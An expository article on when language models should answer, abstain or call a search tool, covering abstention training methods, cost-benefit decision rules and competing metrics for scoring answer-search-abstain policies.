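# Searching instead of abstaining: how language models use retrieval and tools when they do not know

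## What choices does a model have when it does not know the answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation at each step. Training on a very large body of writing leaves many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can later reproduce some of these facts without looking anything up. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. It lacks facts that appear too rarely in the training text for the model to retain, as well as facts newer than the text. When a user asks about a missing fact, the model can guess, decline to answer, or look the answer up.

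Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, use the example of asking who played Benjamin Pierce in the television series MASH. Suppose a small model does not reliably remember that the answer is Alan Alda. If it guesses, it may well name Donald Sutherland, who played the part in the 1970 film, and the reply will read as fluently as a correct one. If it abstains, it avoids giving a false answer but does not help the user. If it searches, it sends a query to a search tool and reads the results. A passage with the series' cast list would give it the answer. But the passages may cover only the film, or some other Pierce, and then the model has to choose again between answering and abstaining, unless it tries another query. Passing the question on in this way is deferral, which postpones the choice until the model may have better evidence.

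A model can abstain without saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests 20 models on 20 datasets, counts as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists three grounds for abstaining: the query is defective or beyond anyone's knowledge, the model is too unsure of its answer, or a reply would go against human values such as safety and privacy. Searching is relevant only to the first two grounds, not to refusing harmful requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate internal direction for each ground, meaning a pattern of activity that experimenters can strengthen or weaken to make the model abstain more or less. It finds that the three directions partly overlap,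 so the grounds may be related inside a model. The experiments covered two models of three to four billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

### How a model looks something up

In retrieval-augmented generation, software called a retriever fetches text before the model answers. It compares the user's question with the passages in a document collection, commonly by turning each into a list of numbers and ranking the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. It then copies the top few passages into the model's context, the text the model reads before it replies. The simplest version does this for every question, whether or not the model needs help.

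With a tool call, the model decides whether to search. It writes a request in an agreed format, for example a search query between two markers. Ordinary computer code around the model recognises the format, interrupts the writing, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues writing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding code the harness.

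A search agent repeats the cycle. Gul and colleagues write one run as a sequence

$$(r_1, h_1, o_1, \ldots, r_l, h_l, o_l, r_{l+1}, \hat{y})$$

in which each $r$ is a stretch of reasoning, each $h$ a request for help, each $o$ the text that comes back, and $\hat{y}$ the final answer. With $l = 0$ the model answers from memory. In their experiments each request returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model could make at most five requests. They also point out that the same model can serve without any search tool: one then stops it as soon as it asks for a search, and treats the request as an abstention.

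A language model with retrieval may find the answer in its own memory or in the retrieved text. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four cases, by whether the model's memory holds the answer and whether the retrieved text does. The model should abstain when neither does. In the other three cases, abstaining means missing a correct answer that was available.

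### Counting answers and abstentions

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Its developers then train it to abstain. It now abstains on 25 of the questions it used to get wrong, as intended, but also on 6 it used to get right. Next, the developers let it use a search tool on those 31 questions. It answers 18 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and still abstains on 5.

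| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Abstains when unsure | 54 | 15 | 31 | 69% | 54% | 78% |
| Searches when unsure | 72 | 23 | 5 | 95% | 72% | 76% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system attempts. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, and precision is the share of its attempts that are correct. Over-abstention is declining to answer a question that the model could have answered. The model did this on 6 of the 60 questions it was able to answer, a rate of 10%.

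Training the model to abstain raised precision by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 6. Adding search raised accuracy well above the starting point, but it also introduced 8 new errors, where the abstaining model had made none. Whether the higher accuracy justifies the new errors depends on how much harm an error does. Published figures are hard to compare because papers define "accuracy" and "precision" differently. For example, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) defines "accuracy" as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model answered, which is labeled precision in the table.

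### How models learn to say "I don't know"

The usual starting point is supervised fine-tuning. Trainers take a model already trained on a large body of text, give it example prompts and the responses they want, and adjust its weights to make each word of those responses more probable. Zhang and colleagues trace much of models' invention of facts to this step. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to answer every question, including those whose answers it never learned, so it learns to produce text that looks like an answer even when it does not know one.

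Their remedy, also used in *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), became a standard method that later work still uses as a baseline. Trainers first ask the model questions with known answers and mark its replies. They then turn each question into a training example, paired with the correct answer if the model got it right or an admission that it does not know if it got it wrong. Finally, they fine-tune the model on all the examples.

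Yang and colleagues replace the answer with a fixed apology for being unable to give one, while the main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in every example. It then adds a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on how the model did on the quiz.

They also differ in how they decide what the model knows. In R-Tuning's basic form, the model answers each question once. Yang and colleagues sample ten replies, and their simplest method counts a question as known if even one is correct. This standard is generous, since it trains the model to answer even questions it gets wrong nine times in ten. Another of their methods labels each reply separately, so a question with nine correct replies and one wrong one yields nine examples of answering and one of abstaining. Gul and colleagues note that the field has no agreed threshold, so the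 line between proper abstention and over-abstention is partly the experimenter's choice.

In preference training, the trainers supply a better and a worse response to each prompt and increase the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this. To train abstention, Gul and colleagues pair the correct answer with "I abstain". They treat the answer as the better response if the model knows it, and the abstention as better if it does not.

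In reinforcement learning the trainers need not supply a response to copy. The model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of attempts at the same question and judges each against the rest. An attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

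$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. Say the model tries the Pierce question eight times, searches twice and finds Alda, and guesses wrongly six times. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the mean is 0.25, the two searching attempts score about +1.73 each, the six guesses about −0.58, and the model becomes more inclined to search. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Such a reward also gives an abstention the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the model has no reason to prefer abstaining to a guess.

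Developers often apply the three methods one after another. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Tülu 3, a family of models with published intermediate versions, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

### Why abstention alone adds no answers

Training a model to say "I don't know" teaches it no new facts. At best, the model abstains where it would have answered wrongly, so it makes fewer errors but answers no more questions correctly. Gul and colleagues use this limitation to argue for searching instead.

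Yang and colleagues' results fit the claim. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and tested it on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model answered 73.71% of the questions correctly and never abstained. The simplest version of the recipe lowered accuracy to 71.30%. The version that labels each reply separately lowered it to 68.88%, and the model then abstained on about 68% of the questions it had failed before and still could not answer. It also abstained on about 16% of the questions it had previously got right. None of the methods they tried raised accuracy above the starting point, though one that has the model state its confidence in words came within half a percentage point of it. These figures slightly overstate the trained models' accuracy, because a reply that contained the right answer counted as correct even if it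 also said "I don't know".

The rule is approximate. After such training, a model does answer some questions correctly that it previously got wrong, though Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have already known the answers and failed to produce them. R-Tuning also shows the model the correct answers to questions it missed, so it could learn a few facts that way. Still, no training set can contain the answers to every question that users will ask later, whereas a search retrieves the fact when the user asks.

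Training the model on more answers can also make it less accurate on questions it could already answer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to give the correct answer to every training question, including the roughly one quarter it was unlikely to know. On a separate set of questions that the model had known how to answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%. The models trained for honesty scored about 96%.

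### Which questions a search can settle

Some questions have no answer to find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" Until the tournament takes place, a search can only confirm that it has not happened. Similarly, more searches will not change the right response to a question about an unsolved scientific problem.

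Other questions rest on a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" No number is correct, but a search may still help by finding the fact that contradicts the premise. The model should then correct the user, which counts as abstention in the sense used here. Often it can do this without searching. After R-Tuning, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters declined 96.6% of the questions in a false-premise set, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Every question in that set should be declined, so the result does not show how often the model declines questions it should answer.

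When a question is underspecified, the user has the missing information. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the American state. A search will return good pages on both Tbilisi and Atlanta but won't show which one the user meant, so the useful reply is to ask. Xie and colleagues pair such questions with similar ones that can be answered, in this case "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?", so that a model cannot do well by reacting to the topic or length of the question. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish underspecified questions from those with unknown answers by checking whether more detail would make the question answerable. For example, a question about how much of a prescribed drug to give a dog becomes answerable once the owner states the dog's weight.

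Some questions have an answer that the system cannot reach. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) call these out-of-database requests in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They took key phrases from a document collection, gathered recent news on the same subjects, had a model write questions from the news, and kept the questions that no retrieved passage of the collection answered. Another system with wider access could answer these questions easily. The same is true of what Kirichenko and colleagues call stale questions, whose answers have changed since the model's training. A model on its own should abstain on these, but a model with web search should usually answer.

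How common each case is depends on where the questions come from. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examined 450 real Google queries for which annotators had found no answer in the supplied Wikipedia article. About half were valid questions with the wrong page attached, or questions that no single paragraph could answer. Another 38% were too vague or ill-formed to have one answer, 3% had a false premise, and in 8% the annotators had overlooked an answer on the page. For the simple factual questions, roughly three quarters of the missing answers were on websites outside Wikipedia and about a fifth were in other Wikipedia articles. Among Japanese questions from a second dataset, 61% were factual questions whose supplied page lacked the answer, and only 2% were ill-formed. For a few questions, the annotator found no answer in any document, including one that asked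 for the name of a Bangladeshi scientist's father.

The wording of a question gives some indication, before any search, of whether a supplied page will answer it. Asai and Choi trained a classifier to predict this from the question alone. It erred on 8.5% of the ill-formed English queries but on 33.9% of the factual questions paired with the wrong page, so the questions that a wider search could have answered were harder to recognise in advance. Questions with false premises were harder still. The classifier got 6 of 14 wrong, while a model that also read the page got only 2 wrong. Fourteen questions are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the models date from 2020, but one would expect this difference if reading the page helps to expose a mistaken assumption.

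## When is a search worth its cost?

In the hypothetical test above, adding search produced 18 more correct answers and 8 new errors. Judging whether that is worthwhile requires deciding how heavily to count the errors and the searches themselves against the correct answers.

### Comparing the three choices

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so that one error cancels out λ correct answers. In the hypothetical test, if searches carry no penalty, searching instead of abstaining raises the total score as long as λ is below 18/8, or 2.25.

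Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of being right if it answers from memory. Its expected score is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for language models from the same payoffs. The model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if λ = 1, more than 75% if λ = 3, and more than 99% if λ = 100. On a test that does not penalise errors, λ is 0 and the model should always guess.

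Research on learning to defer adds another option, which is to hand the case to an expert. The system then has to compare its own chance of being right with the expert's accuracy and fee. A search tool can take the expert's place, except that the model may still abstain after reading the results. Say that a search costs $c$ points, and that afterwards the model answers a share $a$ of the questions, gets a share $q$ of those answers right, and abstains on the rest. Searching then scores

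$$a\,(q - \lambda(1-q)) - c$$

and the model should take whichever of the three options scores highest. The table shows four cases, all with $p$ = 0.3, $c$ = 0.05 and $a$ = 0.9.

| λ | q | Answer from memory | Search | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | Search |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.31 | 0 | Search |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.80 | 0.13 | 0 | Search |
| 3 | 0.7 | −1.80 | −0.23 | 0 | Abstain |

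The model is equally unsure in every row. Its confidence is too low to answer from memory, but that alone doesn't determine whether it should search or abstain. With λ = 3, searching is better than abstaining only if the model's answers after searching are right more than about 76% of the time. A search can also be wasteful when the model is confident. Under the first row's conditions, a model that is more than about 75% sure of its answer does better to answer without searching.

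The last row also depends on how the model behaves after the search, when Chow's rule applies again with a new probability of being right. If the model always chose correctly between answering and abstaining, a search would lose at most its cost of 0.05 on average. The score of −0.23 comes from answering too often on weak evidence. Out of 100 questions, the model in the last row answers 63 correctly and 27 wrongly. Suppose the search results are visibly poor for 30 of these questions, which account for 9 of the correct answers and 21 of the errors. If the model abstains on those 30, it is left with 54 correct answers and 6 errors, and searching scores 0.31.

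Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove a related result for software that gives an agent access to tools before it starts a task. The software works down a list of tools ranked by relevance and must decide where to stop. When it looks one step ahead, adding the next tool is worthwhile only if the expected gain per unit of cost exceeds the weight the operator gives each unit. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 points and costs 6 units, another adds 0.3 points and costs 1 unit, and the operator counts each unit as a loss of 0.2 points. After subtracting costs, the first tool loses 0.6 points and the second gains 0.1, so a rule based on value alone picks the wrong one. Feng and colleagues also show that knowing exactly how likely the current tools are to suffice is not enough to decide whether to add another, just as low confidence alone is not enough to decide whether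 to search.

### Which searches help

To tell whether models search when it helps, one has to compare their results with and without the search. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran each question without a tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. They separate need, utility and affordability. A model needs the tool if its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and can be negative. Affordability is whether the gain justifies the cost of the call. If the budget allows only K calls, they should go to the K questions with the largest gains.

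Their main task used 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations. Seven models wrote a paragraph about each one. GPT-4o then split each paragraph into claims and checked them against the web. A model's score was the share of its claims that GPT-4o judged correct. The table gives the results for four of the models. The figures in brackets show the share of questions on which each model searched.

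| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have raised its score considerably. Llama searched every time. For GPT-5.5, requiring a search raised the average by only 0.01, but choosing the better of the two replies for each name would have raised it by 0.09. Searching must therefore have improved some replies and damaged others by almost as much. The hindsight column overstates what any real policy could achieve because the better reply is chosen after both have been marked, so some of the gain is due to luck. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran at a setting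 that makes replies vary at random.

Wu and colleagues also sorted GPT-OSS-120B's replies into low, middle and high score bands. Without searching, the model scored low or middle on 350 of the 500 names, and a search moved 154 of these (44%) into a higher band. Of the 150 replies that already scored high, 48 (32%) fell to a lower band after a search. Replies in the top band can only stay or fall, so chance variation alone would produce some of those losses. For the name "Sky Blue", the model described the colour from memory and got every claim right, but its score dropped when it searched.

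The models were poor at judging whether they needed a search and whether it would help. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help, whereas GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed none. When Wu and colleagues showed the models the price of each search and their budget, the models often overspent, and some responded to the price in counterproductive ways.

The experiment leaves out abstaining, one of the three choices. It scored a refusal 0, the same as a paragraph with only false claims, so abstaining could never score higher than answering. In the terms used above, λ was 0.

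### Responding to doubt but not to price

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested the arithmetic more directly by telling the models every number except their own chance of being right. Seven open-weight models, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each one they could pick an answer or consult an expert. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee and a further charge for waiting. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it, and the models could not abstain. The rule therefore reduces to asking for help when

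$$p < q - c$$

where $q$ is the expert's accuracy and $c$ the total charge. You and colleagues estimated $p$ for each question from the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options in a separate prompt. They rescaled these to match how often the model was right.

When the penalty for waiting was highest, at 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored at most −0.5, even if the expert was correct. A model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0, so asking was always the worse choice. The seven models still asked on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials.

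All seven models asked for help more often when their estimated chance of being right was lower, but they hardly responded to the expert's accuracy. When help was free and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, asking should have risen under the rule by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. It actually changed by between -4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. A small waiting charge of 0.1 points should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but four of the models asked more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

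Mentioning a wait may partly explain this by drawing attention to the expert. With no points at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking in five of the seven models, in one case by 23 points. The models could read and compare the numbers, picking the larger of two at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to work out which action scored higher from the accuracies and the charge, they were right on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with 50% for always choosing the same action. With both expected scores written out, they were right on 83.4% to 99.7%.

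These models are small, and they had no room to calculate because You and colleagues turned off their reasoning mode and read each decision from the first character of the response. The researchers also picked models that asked for help on between 5% and 95% of questions when help was free and the expert was 80% accurate. In a wider test of 46 models, some of them commercial, the failure was common but not universal. At the highest charge, 16 models clearly asked more than half the time, while for 18 the data did not establish a rate above 5%.

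### Announced penalties and rewards

Models show a similar weakness when choosing between answering and abstaining. Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from three benchmarks and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models could abstain for 0 points and also stated how confident they were. Their abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer did not help.

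Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with a rule that applied the λ/(1+λ) threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised every model's score when the penalty was 10 or more. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 went from −0.610 to −0.033, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, and their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 84 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. On this benchmark, the models' confidence was also inaccurate, which was a large part of the problem.

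Models do react to a reward for abstaining. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, wrote a prompt that asks for a confidence figure, announces +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles about honesty and evidence. With a reward $\gamma$ for abstaining, the threshold for answering becomes

$$\frac{\lambda + \gamma}{1 + \lambda}$$

or 70% for these payoffs. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Asked plainly, it had answered 97% and got 53% of its answers wrong.

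Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, apparently in a version of the prompt without the principles. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have moved the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but the error rate among GPT-5 mini's answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. Since a correct answer earned only 1 point, the best policy was then to abstain every time, yet the model still answered about two thirds of the questions that it could get right. The announced reward seems to work as a hint to abstain more often, and the model does not appear to calculate with it.

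When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence figure, it answered only 25% of the questions and was less selective about which ones it left unanswered.

### Supplying the missing numbers

Models that do not estimate their own chance of being right can be given an estimate. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, put it in the prompt and let the model decide whether to retrieve. In their PopQA experiment, errors carry no penalty, and retrieving multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. The model should retrieve when its accuracy after retrieval, times the discount, is at least its chance of being right from memory. Retrieving every time gave an accuracy of 57.8%. With a discount of 0.5, the expected reward from retrieving is 0.289, so the model should retrieve only if its chance of being right from memory is below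 about 29%.

The model, Qwen3-8B, estimated that last figure poorly, with an expected calibration error of 0.618. Ding and colleagues therefore compared its stated confidence with its results on separate questions and fitted a correction, which cut the error to 0.029. With the corrected figures in its prompt, the model retrieved less often as the cost of retrieval rose.

| Policy | Share retrieved | Accuracy | Reward |
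|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with estimates | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Even without the estimates, the model got a higher reward than either fixed policy. The estimates added only 0.010 to its reward on 1,000 questions, and some of that gain may be chance.

A simpler game gives clearer evidence that a model can reason about whether to search. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the model knows the probability that each box holds it. The model can check a box, which shrinks the eventual prize, or commit to one. Given the same probabilities, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of 100 games when it could reason before acting, and in 20% when it could not.

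This may explain why a similar remedy failed for You et al. They gave three small models a table with their own estimated accuracy and the expected score from consulting the expert, again with reasoning turned off. The table lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in the original version of the test, and their scores mostly fell. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm.

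Ordinary code outside the model can also make the comparison. You et al. had eight models answer trivia questions or pass them to a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. They stored both answers to each question and had a program choose the one with the higher expected score. The program earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did as well with a single accuracy figure for each model as with a separate confidence estimate for each question, so nearly all the gain came from accounting for the larger model's accuracy and the penalty for using it.

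They also fine-tuned three models to make the choice themselves. On new questions with similar charges, the training removed 59% to 87% of the points lost to bad decisions. But when different combinations of accuracy and charge gave the same expected score, the models chose less consistently than before training, so they had not simply learned the rule.

With a real search tool, the model isn't told $q$. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, one to predict need and another to predict utility. The need classifier was more accurate than most models' own judgement. With searches allowed on 40% of the names, using them where predicted need was highest raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78. This comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the model's own policy used its searches on the first questions for which it chose to search. The utility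 classifier was unreliable. Wu and colleagues think this is because it has to predict what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

Asking the model for such forecasts has not worked well either. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that asks the model to estimate its own uncertainty and the gain from each possible next step, then picks the step with the best balance between gain and resources used. On 200 questions that required combining several facts, the estimated gain correlated only weakly with the quality of the final answer (0.148), and the estimated uncertainty hardly at all (0.013). The controller scored 0.236 for answer quality and used 1,294 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while an agent that decided for itself when to search scored 0.266 and used 547.

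## How should a policy that can answer, search or abstain be scored?

Most comparisons are less one-sided than the one between the utility-guided controller and the system it was compared with. More often, one system answers more questions correctly while another makes fewer errors or searches less, so their ranking depends on the measure.

Suppose three policies for choosing whether to answer, search or abstain are tested on 100 questions that all have a correct answer. Policy A never searches. It answers 50 questions from memory, gets 40 right, and abstains on the rest. Policies B and C give the same 50 answers but search once for each of the remaining questions. B then answers all of them, 30 correctly and 20 incorrectly. C abstains when the search results look weak, so it answers 25 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and abstains on 23.

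| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never searches | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| B: searches, then always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| C: searches, then answers or abstains | 65 | 12 | 23 | 50 |

### Stating the penalties

The most direct method is to add up the expected score used earlier, which subtracts λ points for each error. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same score for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With λ = 3, A scores 10, B scores −20 and C scores 29. B gives 30 more correct answers than A but scores lower because it also makes 20 more errors, which subtract 60 points.

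The ranking depends on λ. B is best when λ is below about 0.28, C is best from there to 12.5, and A is best above 12.5. A overtakes B as λ rises past 1.5. Deducting 0.05 points per search, as before, lowers the scores of B and C by 2.5 points each and does not change the order at λ = 3.

A policy's total is positive only if its precision is above λ/(1+λ). Wei and colleagues point out that a penalty of λ = 9 requires 90% precision. None of the eight models they tested in 2024 reached that, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them all with a score of 0.

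The drawback is that someone has to choose λ, and Wei and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The formulas for the other measures in use also fix how errors are weighted against abstentions, though less explicitly.

### Counting searches against correct answers

Tool Productivity, as Gul and colleagues calculate it, divides each correct answer by one plus the number of searches behind it and averages over all $N$ questions:

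$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{correct}_i}{1+m_i}$$

Here $\text{correct}_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the number of searches. A correct answer counts in full if it came from memory, half if it took one search, and a third if it took two. A scores 40%, B scores 40 + 30/2 = 55%, and C scores 40 + 25/2 = 52.5%.

B beats C because errors and abstentions both score zero, which amounts to setting λ to 0. B's 18 additional errors therefore don't lower its score. Neither do the 20 searches after which it answered wrongly, because the discount for searching applies only to correct answers. That discount is so large that a first search raises the expected score only if it more than doubles the chance of a correct answer.

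On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Gul and colleagues found that a model trained without a search tool answered 26.5% of questions correctly and had a Tool Productivity of 26.5. Search-R1, trained to search with no penalty for searching, answered 56.3% correctly but scored only 14.1 because it made three searches per question. The researchers used Tool Productivity to choose which saved version of most models to test, but not for Search-R1, because the measure would have selected a much worse version.

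Tool Productivity has more than one definition. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, which introduced the term, divides the total number of correct answers by the total number of tool calls. By that definition, B scores 1.4, C scores 1.3, and A has no score because it made no calls. The limit on calls also matters. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports more than 3.6 times the Tool Productivity of the earlier paper's method on a set of competition mathematics problems. However, its system could make at most one call, while the earlier results came from runs that allowed three, so the limit may explain part of the difference.

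Neither version shows whether a particular call helped. *ToolGate* (2026) tests this by making agents that work with images and text choose an answer before and after each call. It found that 11.8% of calls turned a wrong choice into a correct one, 9.9% did the reverse, and 78.3% made no immediate difference, though some of these may have helped a later call. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) proposes a similar measure for tasks that an agent either passes or fails, and classifies each call as useful or not by the sign of its marginal utility.

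Xie and colleagues measure cost more fully with Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question, $g$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $x$ is the number it reads, including retrieved text, and $s$ is the number of searches. A lower figure is better. If a question has no correct answer, abstaining counts as correct.

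Suppose the three policies generate 200 tokens and read 200 when they do not search, and generate 300 and read 1,000 when they do. A question then takes 250 units without a search and 1,050 with one. A uses 25,000 units in total, or 625 per correct answer. B and C each use 65,000, or 929 per correct answer for B and 1,000 for C. C ranks last because it used as many units as B but gave fewer correct answers, and the formula does not include its smaller number of errors.

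The price of a search also affects the ranking. If searches were free, TPC would be 571 for B, 615 for C and 625 for A, so A would fall from first place to last. Xie and colleagues base their price of 500 tokens per search on a search service that charges $5 per 1,000 queries and on GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million generated tokens. But at those prices, one search costs the same as about 8,333 generated tokens. At that rate, B's TPC would be about 6,524 and A's would still be 625.

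Xie and colleagues treat a rise in TPC as a sign of over-searching, but TPC can also rise when every search is worthwhile, because the average goes up whenever an additional correct answer uses more units than the earlier ones did. B uses about 1,333 units for each correct answer it adds over A, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the answer. A weak model can also look efficient. The lowest TPC in their main comparison, 133, belongs to a 3-billion-parameter model that had no search tool and answered only 35% of the answerable questions correctly.

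TPC figures are also hard to compare between experiments. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini had a TPC of 1,019.5 with a limit of 10 searches. In a separate test with a limit of 9, its TPC was 7,490.2 at almost the same accuracy.

### Combining accuracy with precision

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, a method for training search agents to admit when they do not know, use a measure called reliability. With accuracy $a$ and abstention rate $r$, both as shares of all questions, it is

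$$(1-r) \times \text{precision} + r \times a$$

Since precision equals $a/(1-r)$, the first term is simply $a$. The whole formula reduces to

$$\text{reliability} = a\,(1+r)$$

The published figures agree. On HotPotQA, the 7-billion-parameter BAPO model had 58.0% accuracy and 66.6% precision, which implies that it abstained on 12.9% of the questions. Multiplying 58.0 by 1.129 gives the reported reliability of 65.5.

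To find the exchange rate, consider what one more question adds to the score on a long test. A correct answer adds in proportion to $1+r$, an abstention in proportion to $a$, and an error nothing. Relative to abstaining, an error therefore cancels

$$\lambda = \frac{a}{1+r-a}$$

correct answers. This comes to 0.36 for A, 2.33 for B and 1.12 for C. An error counts more than six times as heavily against B as against A, although nothing about the harm it does to a user has changed. The measure becomes stricter as a model's accuracy rises and more lenient as its abstention rate rises.

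Liu and colleagues credit the measure to Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, but the original formula is different. Where BAPO has precision, it has truthfulness, the share of responses that are not wrong, and it simplifies to

$$a + r(1-r)$$

Under this version, a model's first abstention is worth as much as a correct answer. Once the model has abstained on more than half of the questions, another abstention is worth less than an error. A model that abstained on half and got the rest wrong would score 25 out of 100, compared with 0 under BAPO's formula.

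The two formulas can also rank real models differently. Xu and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After their training, it answered 17.0% correctly and abstained on 42.6%. Without that training or a system prompt, it answered 24.6% correctly and abstained on 1.6%. Their formula scores the trained model higher, at 41.5 to 26.2, whereas BAPO's scores it lower, at 24.2 to 25.0.

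Xu and colleagues also define a version with a fixed weight α, which makes the exchange rate explicit and simplifies the score to $a + \alpha r$. It gives the same rankings as the expected score with λ = α/(1−α), so a weight of 0.75 corresponds to λ = 3.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, introduce Reliability-Aware F1 (RA-F1) to evaluate AWA-RL, another method for training search agents to abstain. RA-F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower of the two. It also simplifies:

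$$\text{RA-F1} = \frac{2a}{2-r}$$

It divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts plus half the number of abstentions. SimpleQA's F-score uses the same formula.

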